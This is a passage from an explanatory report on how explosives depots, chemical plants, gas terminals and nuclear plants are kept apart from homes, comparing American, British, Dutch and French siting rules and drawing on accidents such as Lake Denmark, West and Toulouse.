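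| 40 | 1.2 psi | 5 percent | Homes, under 100,000 pounds |
| 50 | 0.9 psi | 5 percent | Homes, over 250,000 pounds |

So a house worth $300,000 at the permitted distance would need about $15,000 of repairs. The people inside have "a high degree of protection from death or serious injury", but glass and debris may still hurt some of them. At K = 40, the blast would break 85 percent of the small windows (one foot by two) facing it and practically all larger ones. K would have to be about 150 to save half of the large windows, which for 100,000 pounds of explosives would put the nearest house 1.3 miles away.

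### When fragments set the distance

With K = 40, the formula gives these distances:

- 1,000 pounds: 40 × 10 = 400 feet
- 10,000 pounds: 40 × 21.5 = 862 feet
- 100,000 pounds: 40 × 46.4 = 1,857 feet

Only the last of these is normally the required distance. The formula deals with blast, but an explosion also throws pieces of bomb casing and building. The military counts a fragment as hazardous if it strikes with at least 58 foot-pounds of energy, and its limit where people live is one such fragment per 600 square feet. A standing person takes up about six square feet, so at that limit the chance of being hit is roughly 1 in 100.

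For quantities from 451 to 30,000 pounds, the standard therefore sets a minimum of 1,250 feet, unless a structural analysis supports a shorter distance. The 1,000-pound store must be three times as far away as its blast alone would require. Blast starts to determine the minimum at about 30,000 pounds, where the blast formula reaches 1,250 feet. Tests on particular weapons stored in the open have justified shorter distances, such as 670 feet for one 500-pound bomb and 925 feet for one 2,000-pound bomb.

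On thinly populated land, the minimum distance can fall to 900 feet for up to 11,400 pounds of explosives if no more than 25 people are in any 45-degree sector between 900 and 1,250 feet away. This exception is one of the few places in the standard where the number of people affects the required distance. Otherwise, the distance is the same for a single farmhouse as for a suburb of 5,000 people.

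### The American Table of Distances

Governments regulated where merchants could store explosives long before anyone used this formula. *The American Table of Distances* (Hopler, 2007) traces British law on the subject to 1719. An explosion in 1864 led to a stricter British act in 1875. Massachusetts drew on British work for its own table in 1904.

The national American table began with concern for railroad safety. Manufacturers shipped most explosives by rail and stored them near the tracks, where an explosion could hit a passenger train. Colonel Dunn of the American Railway Association called the manufacturers together to discuss safe storage. According to the Institute of Makers of Explosives' guide to the table (2017), a committee of manufacturers studied almost fifty years of accidental explosions, the largest involving about a million pounds of explosives. The committee published distances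 for homes and railways in December 1910 and added distances for public highways in 1914.

The committee looked for the distance at which houses suffered "substantial structural damage". It ignored broken windows and fallen plaster because it reasoned that people indoors were not in serious danger unless an integral part of the building gave way. The current military standard allows much the same damage.

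### Lake Denmark

The table did not prevent a disaster at the Lake Denmark naval ammunition depot in New Jersey, which had filled up with unused munitions after the First World War. *The 1926 Lake Denmark Explosion* (Winston, 2021) describes how lightning set fire to a storage building made of hollow clay tile on July 10, 1926. Within about ten minutes of the first report of fire, the building had exploded, leaving only a crater. Two more buildings then exploded. The explosions killed 19 people, mostly Marines who were fighting the fires, and injured more than 50. Shells went off for days, and many residents of nearby communities lost their homes or had to leave, according to *Disaster at Lake Denmark* (Motto, 2026).

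Investigators found that one building had held about 1.6 million pounds of TNT. The American Table stopped at 500,000 pounds, so it gave no distance for that much. Today's formula would give

50 × (1,600,000)^(1/3) = 5,850 feet

The explosions damaged buildings up to 8,700 feet away, which is consistent with the formula, since it allows for broken windows well beyond the required distance. But Winston also reports that the explosions destroyed every structure within 2,700 feet, where the military standard would predict about 20 percent damage from the TNT alone. The later explosions and the fires may explain some of the difference.

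After an investigation, Congress ordered the creation of what is now the Department of Defense Explosives Safety Board. According to *Lake Denmark, New Jersey, USA* (2023), a poster from MSIAC, NATO's munitions safety center, the board's first task was to survey ammunition stores so close to towns and industry that they were "a menace to life and property".

The Navy adopted wider spacing and earth-covered concrete magazines (storage buildings for explosives), which made its older depots largely obsolete for storing large quantities long term. It could not easily find enough land to expand them, so it looked for sites inland, in Nevada, Oklahoma, Indiana and Nebraska. It still rebuilt the Lake Denmark depot because the site had direct access to the port of New York.

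### Military and civilian distances

Private companies that store explosives follow a descendant of the 1910 table. It is now the *Table of distances for storage of explosive materials* (27 CFR 555.218), issued by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The table below compares ATF's and the military's distances to inhabited buildings, in feet. The military column assumes an ordinary building above ground.

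| Explosives (pounds) | Military | Civilian, with barricade | Civilian, without barricade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,250 | 400 | 800 |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 865 | 1,730 |
| 30,000 | 1,250 | 1,130 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,857 | 1,815 | 2,000 |
| 300,000 | 3,347 | 2,275 | 2,275 |

A barricade is a bank of earth, a hill or dense woods that screens the magazine from the house. It stops flying debris but does little to weaken the blast farther away. Without a barricade, the civilian distance doubles, up to a limit of 2,000 feet for most larger quantities. The civilian table has no 1,250-foot minimum because commercial explosives usually have no metal casing to break into fragments.

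For small barricaded stores, the civilian distances closely match K = 40. For large ones, the military raises K to 50, while the civilian distance for 300,000 pounds corresponds to a K of only about 34. A house at that distance would receive 1.2 to 1.7 psi of blast pressure, by the military's figures. The civilian table ends at 300,000 pounds, so a company with more must divide it among several magazines.

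Neither table limits how many homes can stand just beyond the minimum distance. The Institute considers the distances reasonable for rural areas, but it warns against storing large quantities in built-up areas because blast damage varies from house to house, and with enough houses at the minimum distance, some are likely to suffer more damage than expected. A density criterion like the NRC's would address this, but the tables leave it to the operator's judgment.

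### Trading pounds for feet

An operator who is short of land can store less. The military standard prints the formula in reverse, so that anyone can look up how much a given distance allows:

W = (D / K)³

Suppose a depot has 100,000 pounds of explosives in an ordinary building and the nearest house is 1,857 feet away. If someone builds a new house at 1,474 feet, the limit drops to 50,000 pounds. If the new house is at 1,250 feet, a third closer than the original one, the limit drops by 70 percent, to 30,000 pounds.

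The fragment rule sharply lowers the storage limit just inside 1,250 feet. At 1,240 feet, the operator may store about 450 pounds, unless an exception applies or an engineer can show that the building would produce less debris. However, the standard accepts facilities that earlier rules had allowed at 1,235 or 1,245 feet.

The operator can also divide the explosives. Two magazines with 50,000 pounds each need 1,474 feet to the nearest house, instead of 1,857 feet for all 100,000 pounds together, if an explosion in one would not set off the other. With a barricade between them, they must stand about 220 feet apart, or they count as one store. Earth cover also reduces the required distance. A standard earth-covered magazine with 100,000 pounds needs 1,625 feet in front and at the sides but only 1,250 feet behind. At 250,000 pounds, earth cover no longer reduces the distance.

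A depot manager can shorten the required distance by removing some explosives, whereas reactor designers had to persuade a regulator that sprays or filters would work in an accident. This makes the depot rule unusually easy to adapt when land is scarce, but the distance protects the neighbors only as long as the depot stays under its explosives limit. Lake Denmark became more dangerous as the Navy delivered more ammunition, even though the houses and magazines stayed where they were.

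### Waivers

The military can also accept the risk of keeping explosives closer to people than the required distance, which its standard allows for "strategic or compelling operational requirements". A waiver normally lasts up to five years, while the service corrects the problem. Officials must review it at least every two years, and the official who grants it must control the resources needed for the correction. An exemption permits a long-term violation, and officials must review it at least every five years.

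New construction that breaks the rule needs approval from the secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force, even if there is a plan to evacuate people or temporarily reduce the amount of explosives. The services must record how many people each waiver or exemption exposes and how much a correction would cost, but the waiver provisions do not require them to consult nearby residents.

Many older facilities need no waiver, because a building that met the rules when the military approved it can stay in use for the rest of its useful life if its purpose has not changed, the hazard has not grown, redesign is impractical and operations require the full quantity of explosives.

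If a site cannot meet the required distances, the standard also permits siting based on calculated risk. The Institute of Makers of Explosives has offered software for these calculations since 2007. The software estimates both the probability of an explosion and the damage it would cause. It therefore relies on uncertain accident frequencies, which the distance tables avoid, at the sites where people are closest.

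### The Tennessee explosion

On October 10, 2025, explosions destroyed a building at Accurate Energetic Systems, an explosives manufacturer near McEwen, Tennessee. CSB's *Fatal Explosion at Accurate Energetic Systems* (2026), an update from the federal Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, reports that the building held about 24,600 pounds of explosives and that about 23,000 pounds detonated or burned. All 16 people inside, all of them employees, died. Another employee, in a vehicle near the building, was seriously injured, and six more, in or near other buildings on the site, reported injuries. Eggers (2026), in *Tennessee became the face of the nation's deadliest 21st century explosion*, gave the same death toll a year after the explosion.

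For 23,000 pounds, the formula gives 1,138 feet for blast, and the military's fragment minimum raises that to 1,250 feet. The explosion threw debris a little over 700 feet, including one of the kettles used to melt the explosives. It also destroyed vehicles in a parking lot about 250 feet away. That distance is K = 8.8, close to the K = 9 at which vehicles are expected to be a total loss under the military standard.

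The CSB lists no injuries among people outside the company. This is only weak evidence that the rule works, because the update does not give the distance to the nearest home. If that home was a mile away, the accident shows little about what would have happened to a family at 1,250 feet.

The company had limited the building to 30,000 pounds of explosives because of its distance from other structures, and the building held less than that. The distance rules did not protect the people inside. The building also had offices, a break room and a warehouse for non-explosive goods, and the dead included a shipping clerk and a night supervisor who had stayed to hand over the shift. Under the military standard, military facilities are to expose as few people as possible, for as short a time as possible, to as little explosive as possible.

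In April 2026 the state's workplace safety agency cited the company for 100 violations, 59 of them willful, and imposed its largest penalty ever (TOSHA's *Statement Regarding Tennessee OSHA’s Investigation into Accurate Energy Systems* (2026)). The penalty was about $3.1 million, for dangerous working conditions (WPLN News' *AES fined $3M for indifference to worker safety*). The CSB had not determined the cause by March.

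It is also unclear which distance table, if any, legally applied to the building. The civilian table covers outdoor storage magazines, according to an ATF guide, and the federal rule reproduced on CustomsMobile does not require explosives "in the process of manufacture" to be kept in magazines. The Department of Defense holds private plants to standards equivalent to its own, but only for work under its contracts, and the building was making commercial explosives that day. The CSB is examining the industry's guidance for such plants.

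Three months earlier, an explosion at a fireworks facility in Esparto, California, had killed seven people, also workers (CBS News' *1 year after Esparto fireworks explosion killed 7, families still pursue justice*). The Institute of Makers of Explosives goes further, saying that no magazine explosion has ever caused a death or serious injury "within the distances specified" by the American Table, presumably meaning among people at least as far away as the table requires. The claim covers only storage, and the institute is a trade association whose members in 2017 included Accurate Energetic Systems.

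## How are homes and chemical plants kept apart?

The distance tables for explosives work because the weight of explosives in a building largely determines how far the blast reaches. It is harder to write such a table for chemical plants because their hazards differ. Chlorine can drift for miles, burning gasoline mainly endangers people nearby, and ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer, is stable in normal storage but can detonate in a fire. Britain, the Netherlands and France each keep homes away from such plants in a different way. The United States mostly requires operators to report how far an accident could reach.

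### The European duty

European law on chemical accidents is named after Seveso, an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. The first Seveso directive, passed in 1982, did not control building near plants. The European Union (1996) added that control when it revised the directive, after two accidents in 1984 had shown the danger of homes close to hazardous sites. Gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, and explosions at a liquefied gas terminal killed about 500 in a crowded district outside Mexico City.

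The European Union's current Seveso directive, Seveso III (*Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2012), requires governments to maintain "appropriate safety distances" between hazardous sites and homes, public buildings, recreational areas and, as far as possible, major transport routes. For existing plants, it calls for additional technical measures so that the risk does not grow. The directive covers more than 12,000 sites, according to Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (2019).

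The directive does not say what distance is appropriate. The EU's Joint Research Centre compared national practices and found four methods, which it linked to each country's geography, economy and history of accidents. A house 700 meters from a gas tank can therefore be acceptable in one member state and not in another.

### Britain: advice by zone

Britain has left the EU, but its planning law still applies the Seveso duty. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) draws three lines around each major hazard site, where a typical resident's yearly chance of receiving a "dangerous dose" of heat, blast or toxic gas would be 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million. Such a dose would cause everyone exposed severe distress, send some to the hospital and kill about 1 percent. HSE calculates the lines from the largest quantity the site has permission to store, even if the operator normally keeps less.

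The lines enclose an inner, a middle and an outer zone. HSE gives each proposed building a sensitivity level from 1 to 4, based on how many people would use it and how hard it would be to get them to safety. Level 1 covers ordinary workplaces, Level 2 most small housing developments, Level 3 places for vulnerable people, and Level 4 the largest of those places and very large outdoor venues. The zone and the level determine HSE's advice, which the table shows for two sizes of warehouse and two sizes of school.

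| Proposed building | Level | Inner zone | Middle zone | Outer zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-story warehouse, 60 workers | 1 | No objection | No objection | No objection |
| Two-story warehouse, 120 workers | 2 | Advises against | No objection | No objection |
| School on 1 hectare | 3 | Advises against | Advises against | No objection |
| School on 2 hectares | 4 | Advises against | Advises against | Advises against |

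HSE accepts the small warehouse even in the inner zone because its workers are likely to be fit and a manager can organize them quickly in an emergency. A warehouse moves to Level 2 if any building holds 100 or more people or has three or more occupied floors. A day school moves to Level 4 if its site is larger than 1.4 hectares (about 3.5 acres).

The zones are based on individual risk, but these size limits also account for societal risk, since an accident at the large school could harm many more children at once. Housing is also classified by size, with one or two houses at Level 1, up to 30 usually at Level 2, and more than 30 at Level 3. National guidance tells planners to watch for developers splitting a large project into several applications to stay under the limit.

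HSE is more lenient with existing buildings. If the school on 2 hectares already stands in the outer zone and an extension would add no more than 10 percent to its population, HSE treats the extension as Level 3 and does not object. But its advice on a new house is the same whether or not other houses already stand closer to the plant.

HSE added a fourth zone for large gasoline depots after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield depot north of London. The zone extends 150 meters from the walls around the tanks. Even the small warehouse would fail there under HSE's *Land use planning advice around large scale petrol storage sites*.

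HSE can only advise the local council, which may approve a building against that advice if it thinks the benefits justify the risk. HSE can then ask a government minister to take over the decision in England and Wales, but normally does so only in cases of exceptional concern. A court ruled in 1999 that councils should give "great weight" to HSE's advice. HSE's *About land use planning* explains that Britain is small and densely populated, and that much of its undeveloped land is too remote or environmentally valuable for industry. A binding limit would give councils less choice over how to use the land they have.

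### The Netherlands: a legal limit

The Dutch government set a binding limit on risk after a fireworks depot exploded in a residential district of Enschede in May 2000, killing 23 people. Under a 2004 decree, the yearly chance of death from an accident at a hazardous site could not exceed one in a million at homes, schools, hospitals and similar buildings. The limit applied to existing homes too, and the authorities had until 2010 to bring them within it. They could do this by making the plant safer or moving the plant or the homes.

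A Dutch council cannot approve a house where the risk is above the limit, even if the town badly needs homes. However, the Dutch calculate the risk of death, while the British calculate the risk of receiving a dangerous dose, so a Dutch boundary is not necessarily farther from the plant than a British one set at the same numerical risk level.

The hypothetical gas depot from the beginning shows the difference. The yearly chance of death at the near edge of the hamlet is 0.2 in a million, well within the Dutch limit. But the explosion would give everyone there more than a dangerous dose, so the British figure is the explosion's frequency, about 2 in a million per year. That puts the hamlet's near edge in the middle zone. With about 80 homes, the hamlet would be large enough for Level 3, and HSE would advise against it if someone proposed it today.

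The Netherlands, where the limit is binding, would therefore allow the hamlet, while Britain's HSE, which only gives advice, would object to it. In practice the gap would be somewhat smaller, because HSE accounts for the protection that buildings give and the Dutch calculation does not.

The Environment and Planning Act, in force since January 1, 2024, kept the one-in-a-million limit but changed how councils deal with societal risk. Under the old system, they compared each site with a guideline of at most one accident with 10 or more deaths in 100,000 years and one with 100 or more deaths in 10 million years. The guideline was not binding, but a council that allowed more building nearby had to justify the risk.

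The new law replaces that comparison with "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic gas. In these areas, an accident could endanger people's lives even indoors, unless their building has extra protection. The explosion area, for example, extends to where the blast pressure falls to 10 kilopascals, or about 1.5 psi. In the fire and explosion areas, councils can require stronger walls or windows for new buildings, and they generally have to for schools and hospitals.

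The Dutch system now combines a risk-based limit on where people may live with a consequence-based test of how their homes are built. The hamlet would be inside the explosion area, since the blast there is 2 to 3 psi. Councils can understand these areas more easily than an F-N curve, but an area doesn't show how likely the accident is, so a council may put as much effort into a very rare explosion as into a much more likely one.

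### France: paying to fix old mistakes

On September 21, 2001, about 300 tonnes of ammonium nitrate exploded at the AZF fertilizer factory in Toulouse, France, killing 31 people and damaging thousands of homes. To deal with homes that already stood beside plants, a 2003 French law required a prevention plan, known by its French initials as a PPRT, for the area around each of the most dangerous existing sites.

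*Gestion des risques liés aux installations classées pour la protection de l'environnement* (2023), by the national audit court, the Cour des comptes, describes how the plans work. The state first looks for ways to make the plant safer. It can order safety work beyond the normal requirements if the work costs less than the property purchases it would avoid.

Where the worst dangers remain, especially from accidents that could kill people quickly, the authorities can expropriate a property, which means buying it whether or not the owner agrees. In less dangerous areas, owners can stay or demand that the authorities buy them out. Farther out, a plan can require owners to strengthen their homes, for example by covering windows with film that holds broken glass together. Each plan also restricts new building.

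The government meant to finish all the plans by July 2008 but did not issue the implementing decree until 2005. By January 2010, only 28 of the 421 plans needed had been approved, according to *plans de prévention des risques*, a parliamentary question by André Gerin. By September 2023, 379 of the 409 plans the state eventually ordered were in force, according to the Cour des comptes. Most of the rest had lapsed because courts struck them down or the plants closed.

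Carrying out the plans has taken longer. The table shows the property purchases completed by July 1, 2023.

| Measure | Ordered or offered | Completed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, expropriation | 100 | 81 | 81% |
| Homes, voluntary buyout | 262 | 145 | 55% |
| Businesses, expropriation | 79 | 39 | 49% |
| Businesses, voluntary buyout | 169 | 57 | 34% |

Buyouts are few partly because some owners choose not to request them. Owners have six years to ask, and that period had already ended for more than a quarter of the eligible properties. A family that stays may be making a reasonable decision, but it still lives in an area the state considers dangerous enough to offer to buy the house.

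The operator, the state and the local authorities normally pay a third each for the purchases if the total is at most €30 million. By June 2022, the state had committed €114.2 million and paid €30.7 million. By the end of 2025, it had committed a little over €41 million and paid nearly €20 million in the Rhône department around Lyon alone, according to the regional environment office (DREAL Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes, 2026).

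Extra safety work at the plants was much better value. In 24 plans, operators did €364 million of this work, of which the state paid €138 million. It shrank the danger areas, which avoided €1.5 billion of property purchases. As with the sprays and filters at American reactors, the saving depends on the equipment working during an accident.

### Why so few homes are stronger

The plans require owners to strengthen about 15,800 homes. A tax credit covers 40 percent of the first €20,000 spent on each home, and the operator and local authorities together pay at least another 50 percent. For €20,000 of work, an owner would pay up to €2,000 and might also have to advance the €8,000 that the tax credit later repays. If every home needed the full €20,000, the program would cost €316 million, about a fifth of the cost of the purchases that the extra work at the plants avoided.

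Even so, progress has been slow. By July 2022, contractors had finished work on 2,581 of the 12,039 homes whose owners could get help from a support program, or 21 percent. About 15 percent of owners around one site in Marseille refused to take part, compared with 63 percent around two other sites, at Jarrie and Roussillon. The window film also needs replacing every 7 to 10 years, according to Amaris, an association of local governments near hazardous industry, so some owners may have to replace it before their neighbors have installed theirs.

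Cost is not the only obstacle to securing homes. In Saint-Fons, near Lyon, public bodies and industry cover the full cost of the work, but owners had secured only 28 percent of 815 homes, according to *Vallée de la chimie*, a January 2026 parliamentary question by Idir Boumertit. He blamed a complicated process, reluctant owners, and social and language barriers. In December 2025, an accident at a chemical plant in the town killed two workers, and residents of four municipalities had to stay indoors.

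The government has repeatedly extended the deadline. For plans approved before 2016, it is now January 1, 2027. In August 2026, Alexis Corbière pointed out in *Maintien du soutien financier de l'État aux travaux prescrits par les PPRT* that the tax credit expires the day before. He asked the government to keep paying and noted that it was due to give parliament an evaluation by September 30.

About 9 million people live in the 800 municipalities that the plans affect, according to AMARIS's *PPRT, les collectivités à l'heure du premier bilan* (2023). Far fewer live inside the danger areas, which usually cover only part of a municipality. The Cour des comptes found that nobody monitors whether neighboring businesses and public buildings have been made safe. It also found that freight yards and ports that handle dangerous goods do not need such plans, even though accidents at some of them could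 kill people outside.

### The United States: reporting the distance

American chemical plant operators must work out how far an accident could reach, but no general federal rule keeps homes outside that distance. The Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program applies to sites that hold more than a threshold quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances. For the worst case, the operator assumes the largest tank or pipe loses all its contents. A toxic gas is assumed to escape over ten minutes in light wind and stable air. A flammable gas is assumed to form a cloud and explode, and the operator calculates how far away the blast pressure falls to 1 psi.

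One method the EPA offers for propane uses the same cube root as the explosives rule:

distance in meters = 17 × (0.1 × W × 9.9)^(1/3)

Here W is the weight of propane in kilograms. A kilogram of propane releases 9.9 times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, but the formula assumes that only a tenth of that energy goes into the blast. For a tank with 560 tonnes, the distance is

17 × (0.1 × 560,000 × 9.9)^(1/3) = 1,400 meters

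If the hypothetical depot had a tank of that size, the whole hamlet would be inside the circle. The operator would estimate the number of people inside, note whether there were any homes, schools or hospitals, and send the results to the EPA. The program would not stop a developer from then building 500 more homes there. The local government would decide whether to allow them, if it has zoning.

In the worst-case estimate, the operator may count passive protections, such as a wall around the tank, but not valves or sprinklers that have to activate. This makes the estimate more cautious than the French method, which gives credit for safety equipment. But it protects people only if those who know about it act on it, such as a fire department planning an evacuation or a family choosing a house.

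### West, Texas

The town of West, Texas, had no such estimate for its most dangerous chemical. On April 17, 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260.

The CSB, which investigated the accident, found that an intermediate school was about 550 feet from the plant, with a nursing home and an apartment complex nearby. The explosion severely damaged all three. Two of the three members of the public who died lived in the apartments, and the third lived in the nursing home. The school was empty because the explosion happened just before 8 p.m. The CSB warned that many children could have been hurt if it had happened during school hours.

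Texas investigators estimated that the explosion was as powerful as 15,000 to 20,000 pounds of TNT. For that amount, the military's explosives rule would require ordinary homes to be at least 1,250 feet away. The school was at a K of 20 to 22, where the military expects damage of roughly 20 to 50 percent of a building's value. The damage at West was at least that bad, so the explosives rule would have been a useful warning to the town.

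The company had filed a worst-case estimate, but only for ammonia, which it also stored. Ammonium nitrate was not on the EPA's list of regulated substances, so the company did not have to calculate how far an ammonium nitrate explosion would reach. The CSB found 19 other sites in Texas that stored more than 10,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate within half a mile of a school, hospital or nursing home.

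### The American rule in late 2026

The accident led to a presidential order on chemical safety, and the EPA strengthened its program in January 2017. The agency repealed many of the changes in 2019 and restored or expanded many of them in 2024. In February 2026 it proposed to loosen the program again. Each version has drawn lawsuits, and Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) predicts that the next one will too.

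The 2024 rule requires many refineries and chemical plants to study safer technologies. The new proposal would keep that requirement only for certain newly built processes, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). The proposal would also either drop the outside audits that the 2024 rule introduced or require them only after two accidents in five years. In August the law firm expected a final rule by the end of the year. Until the EPA finishes it, operators must follow the existing rule.

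EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposes changes to the siting provision. The 2024 version requires operators to consider in their hazard studies how close the public is to the plant, but it does not require any particular distance. The 2024 rule also left ammonium nitrate off the list of regulated substances, so a depot like the one in West, Texas, would still not have to report how far an explosion of its fertilizer could reach.

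The EPA estimates in the federal regulatory agenda that the changes would save companies about $235 million to $242 million a year. It argues that it has no specific data showing that the requirements it wants to remove would reduce accidents. Serious accidents at any one plant are rare, so collecting such data could take many years, and the EPA has rewritten the program three times in the past decade.

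Critics stress the number of people exposed. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the rollback, says that more than 175 million Americans live under the threat of chemical disasters. That figure includes everyone an accident might reach, so it is a poor guide to how many are likely to be harmed. An LA School Report opinion article, *Gutting EPA Rules on Toxic Chemicals Puts Millions of Schoolkids at Risk* (2026), describes a Memorial Day weekend when a chemical tank in the Los Angeles area was at risk of exploding, and 50,000 residents and more than 20 schools had to evacuate.

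### The exception for gas terminals

Liquefied natural gas terminals are an exception to the American approach. They store natural gas as a liquid at about –162°C. If the liquid spills, it can burn in a pool or evaporate into a cloud that ignites later. In 1979 Congress told the Department of Transportation to consider, when writing siting standards, the present and future population near a terminal and the "need to encourage remote siting".

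The department's rules, in 49 CFR Part 193, require one exclusion zone for heat and another for vapor. As with a reactor's exclusion area, the terminal's operator or a government agency must have legal control over all activities in both zones for as long as the terminal operates.

Part 193 takes its heat limits from a 2001 standard of the National Fire Protection Association. The limits apply to a fire that fills the walled basin built to catch a spill. The table's last column gives distances for a hypothetical fire whose heat is 30 kilowatts per square meter at 100 meters and falls with the square of the distance.

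| Place outside the terminal | Heat limit (kilowatts per square meter) | Distance in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the property, if someone could build there | 30 | 100 m |
| Existing homes, schools, hospitals and similar buildings | 9 | 183 m |
| Outdoor places where 50 or more people gather | 5 | 245 m |

The limit is strictest for outdoor crowds because no walls shield them. Heat of 5 kilowatts per square meter can blister bare skin in about half a minute. A real calculation also includes wind, which tilts the flames toward people downwind.

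The vapor zone ends where the average concentration of gas in the air falls to 2.5 percent. Natural gas needs a concentration of about 5 percent to burn, and the margin allows for pockets where the gas is more concentrated than average. The calculation usually assumes that a pipe spills for ten minutes in a light wind and stable air. The sudden collapse of a whole tank could send the cloud much farther.

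As under other consequence-based rules, an operator cannot shorten the distances by arguing that a fire is unlikely. It can shorten them by building a smaller basin, which makes a smaller fire, or by installing a faster shutdown system, which can limit the spill. Part 193 doesn't limit how many people may live just outside the zones, so a terminal beside a large town can meet the rule.

### Who pays for the distance?

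The systems differ most in when someone has to pay, and who it is.

| System | New homes near a plant | Homes already there | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The council decides after HSE's advice | They stay | Landowners who cannot build |
| Netherlands | Illegal where the yearly risk of death exceeds one in a million | The authorities had to meet the limit by 2010 | Landowners, operators and the state |
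| France | The plan restricts them | Safer plants, buyouts and stronger buildings | Operators, taxpayers and some homeowners |
| United States, most chemical plants | Local zoning decides | They stay | Neighbors, if there is an accident |
| United States, gas terminals | The exclusion zones must stay clear of them | The operator must keep its distance | The operator |

Refusing a new housing development costs a British council almost nothing. The landowner loses profit and the families must live elsewhere, but safety budgets leave out both losses, so the system looks cheaper than it is. France's costs are easier to see because it is paying to correct decisions made decades ago. In the 24 plans that ordered extra safety work, buying the affected property would have cost an average of about €63 million per plan, while the work cost about €15 million.

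The benefits are harder to measure because nobody can count the deaths that a refused building permit prevented. The American system costs the least as long as nothing explodes. The CSB reported about $230 million in insurance-related losses from the explosion at West, but the company had only $1 million of liability insurance. A company with so little insurance had no strong financial reason to keep its fertilizer away from a school, though one accident cannot prove that a national distance rule would be worth its cost.

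## What happens when people move in after the plant is built?

Most siting rules apply to a location once, before construction, but a plant may run for half a century while the nearest town grows. Encroachment is new housing or other development built closer to an existing hazardous facility. American reactor regulation does little to prevent it, because the NRC applies its density criterion only when it approves a site and for about five years afterward, and it has no power over local zoning.

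The average number of people living within 10 miles of an American nuclear plant rose from 39,762 in 1980 to 64,363 in 2010, according to an Associated Press investigation in CBS News' *Population density around nuke plants soars*. The number of sites also grew, from 38 to 65, so part of the increase may reflect where utilities built the later plants. But the nearby population more than doubled at 12 sites. The table gives the AP's counts for three plants and the densities they imply, for comparison with the NRC's limit of 500 people per square mile.

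| Plant | People within 10 miles, earlier | People within 10 miles, 2010 | Density, earlier | Density, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Point, New York | About 204,000 (1980) | 268,906 | 648 | 856 |
| Saint Lucie, Florida | 43,332 (1980) | 202,010 | 138 | 643 |
| Shearon Harris, North Carolina | 24,700 (1990) | 94,465 | 79 | 301 |

At this radius, Saint Lucie would have passed the density test in 1980 and failed it in 2010. The Lincoln Daily News (2011) reported that federal regulators considered the land around Shearon Harris rural and thinly populated when they allowed construction in 1978, although Raleigh was only 20 miles away. The population around the plant nearly quadrupled in 20 years but was still within the limit. A large percentage increase is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a site has become unsuitable.

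### Indian Point and Limerick

Consolidated Edison expected the population around Indian Point to grow. Its *Site and Environment* (1967), part of the application for a third reactor there, put the population within 15 miles at about 327,000 in 1960 and forecast 670,000 by 1980. About 53,000 people, or 675 per square mile, already lived within five miles.

The reactor could still meet the AEC's distance rules. The low population zone, which had about 66 residents, extended 1,100 meters, so the population center distance had to be at least 1,467 meters, or 0.9 miles. The center of Peekskill, the nearest city, was two and a half miles away. The company expected Peekskill to grow from 19,000 people to 30,000, but the reactor would still have met the rules unless the city also spread much closer to the plant.

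Owning the land is the most reliable protection against encroachment, because nobody else can build on it, but the operator pays for that land. Consolidated Edison owned the whole Indian Point site, about 250 acres, which was about a tenth of 1 percent of the land within 10 miles.

*Nuclear Facilities & Population Density within 10 Miles* (ITS Mapping and Analysis Center, 2005) gives a population of 308,415 for that 10-mile circle, based on the 2000 census, which is higher than the AP's count. The difference may come from census areas that lie partly outside the circle. Indian Point's last reactor closed in 2021 under an agreement with New York State, whose governor had argued that the area could not be evacuated in a severe accident.

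The Limerick plant, northwest of Philadelphia, is still running. Its two reactors entered commercial service in 1986 and 1990, according to the Pennsylvania Emergency Management Agency's *Limerick Generating Station Fact Sheet* (2023). About 6.8 million people lived within 50 miles of the plant in 1980. A later count in the Disaster Accountability Project's *Emergency and Evacuation Planning Dangerously Inadequate for More Than 8.1 Million People* is about 19 percent higher. Much of that area is Philadelphia and its suburbs, so the increase shows little about how many people moved close to the plant.

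The 20-mile figure is more useful. According to county comments in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Appendix A*, 1,365,850 people lived within 20 miles of the plant in 2010, or 1,087 per square mile, more than twice the density criterion. The county was particularly worried about growth near the plant and whether the roads could handle an evacuation.

NRC licensing records show that Limerick's owner forecast the nearby population partly by counting residential electricity meters in its own territory and multiplying by 2.88 people per meter. For the decades after 2000, it assumed growth of 20 percent every ten years. Such a forecast is a weak basis for deciding whether a site will still be suitable 40 years later, though it may be good enough for planning roads.

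### What can the regulator do?

The NRC can make the owner and the local authorities prepare for the larger population. Since 1980 it has required an emergency planning zone of about 10 miles around each large reactor, where authorities must be ready to evacuate people or tell them to stay indoors. A federal task force had recommended that distance in 1978, expecting that most meltdowns would not require either measure beyond 10 miles and that even the worst would rarely cause immediately life-threatening doses there. In a second zone, out to 50 miles, states plan only to keep contaminated food and water away from people.

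The zone does not limit how many people may live there. A town two miles from a reactor can approve a thousand new homes, and planners must then work out how to evacuate the new residents. After each ten-year census, NRC rules require the reactor's owner to re-estimate how long an evacuation would take. Between censuses, the owner must update the estimate if growth would add 30 minutes or 25 percent to the longest evacuation time, whichever is less.

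No federal rule sets a maximum evacuation time. A 2004 study estimated that clearing Indian Point's zone in snow would take 12 hours, while federal agencies acknowledged that a release could begin within half an hour of an accident, CBS News reported. Comparing the two figures is somewhat unfair to the planners, because most people would get out well before the last car and the wind would carry the release over only part of the zone. Still, a regulator probably can't judge an evacuation plan without deciding how much time people have to leave.

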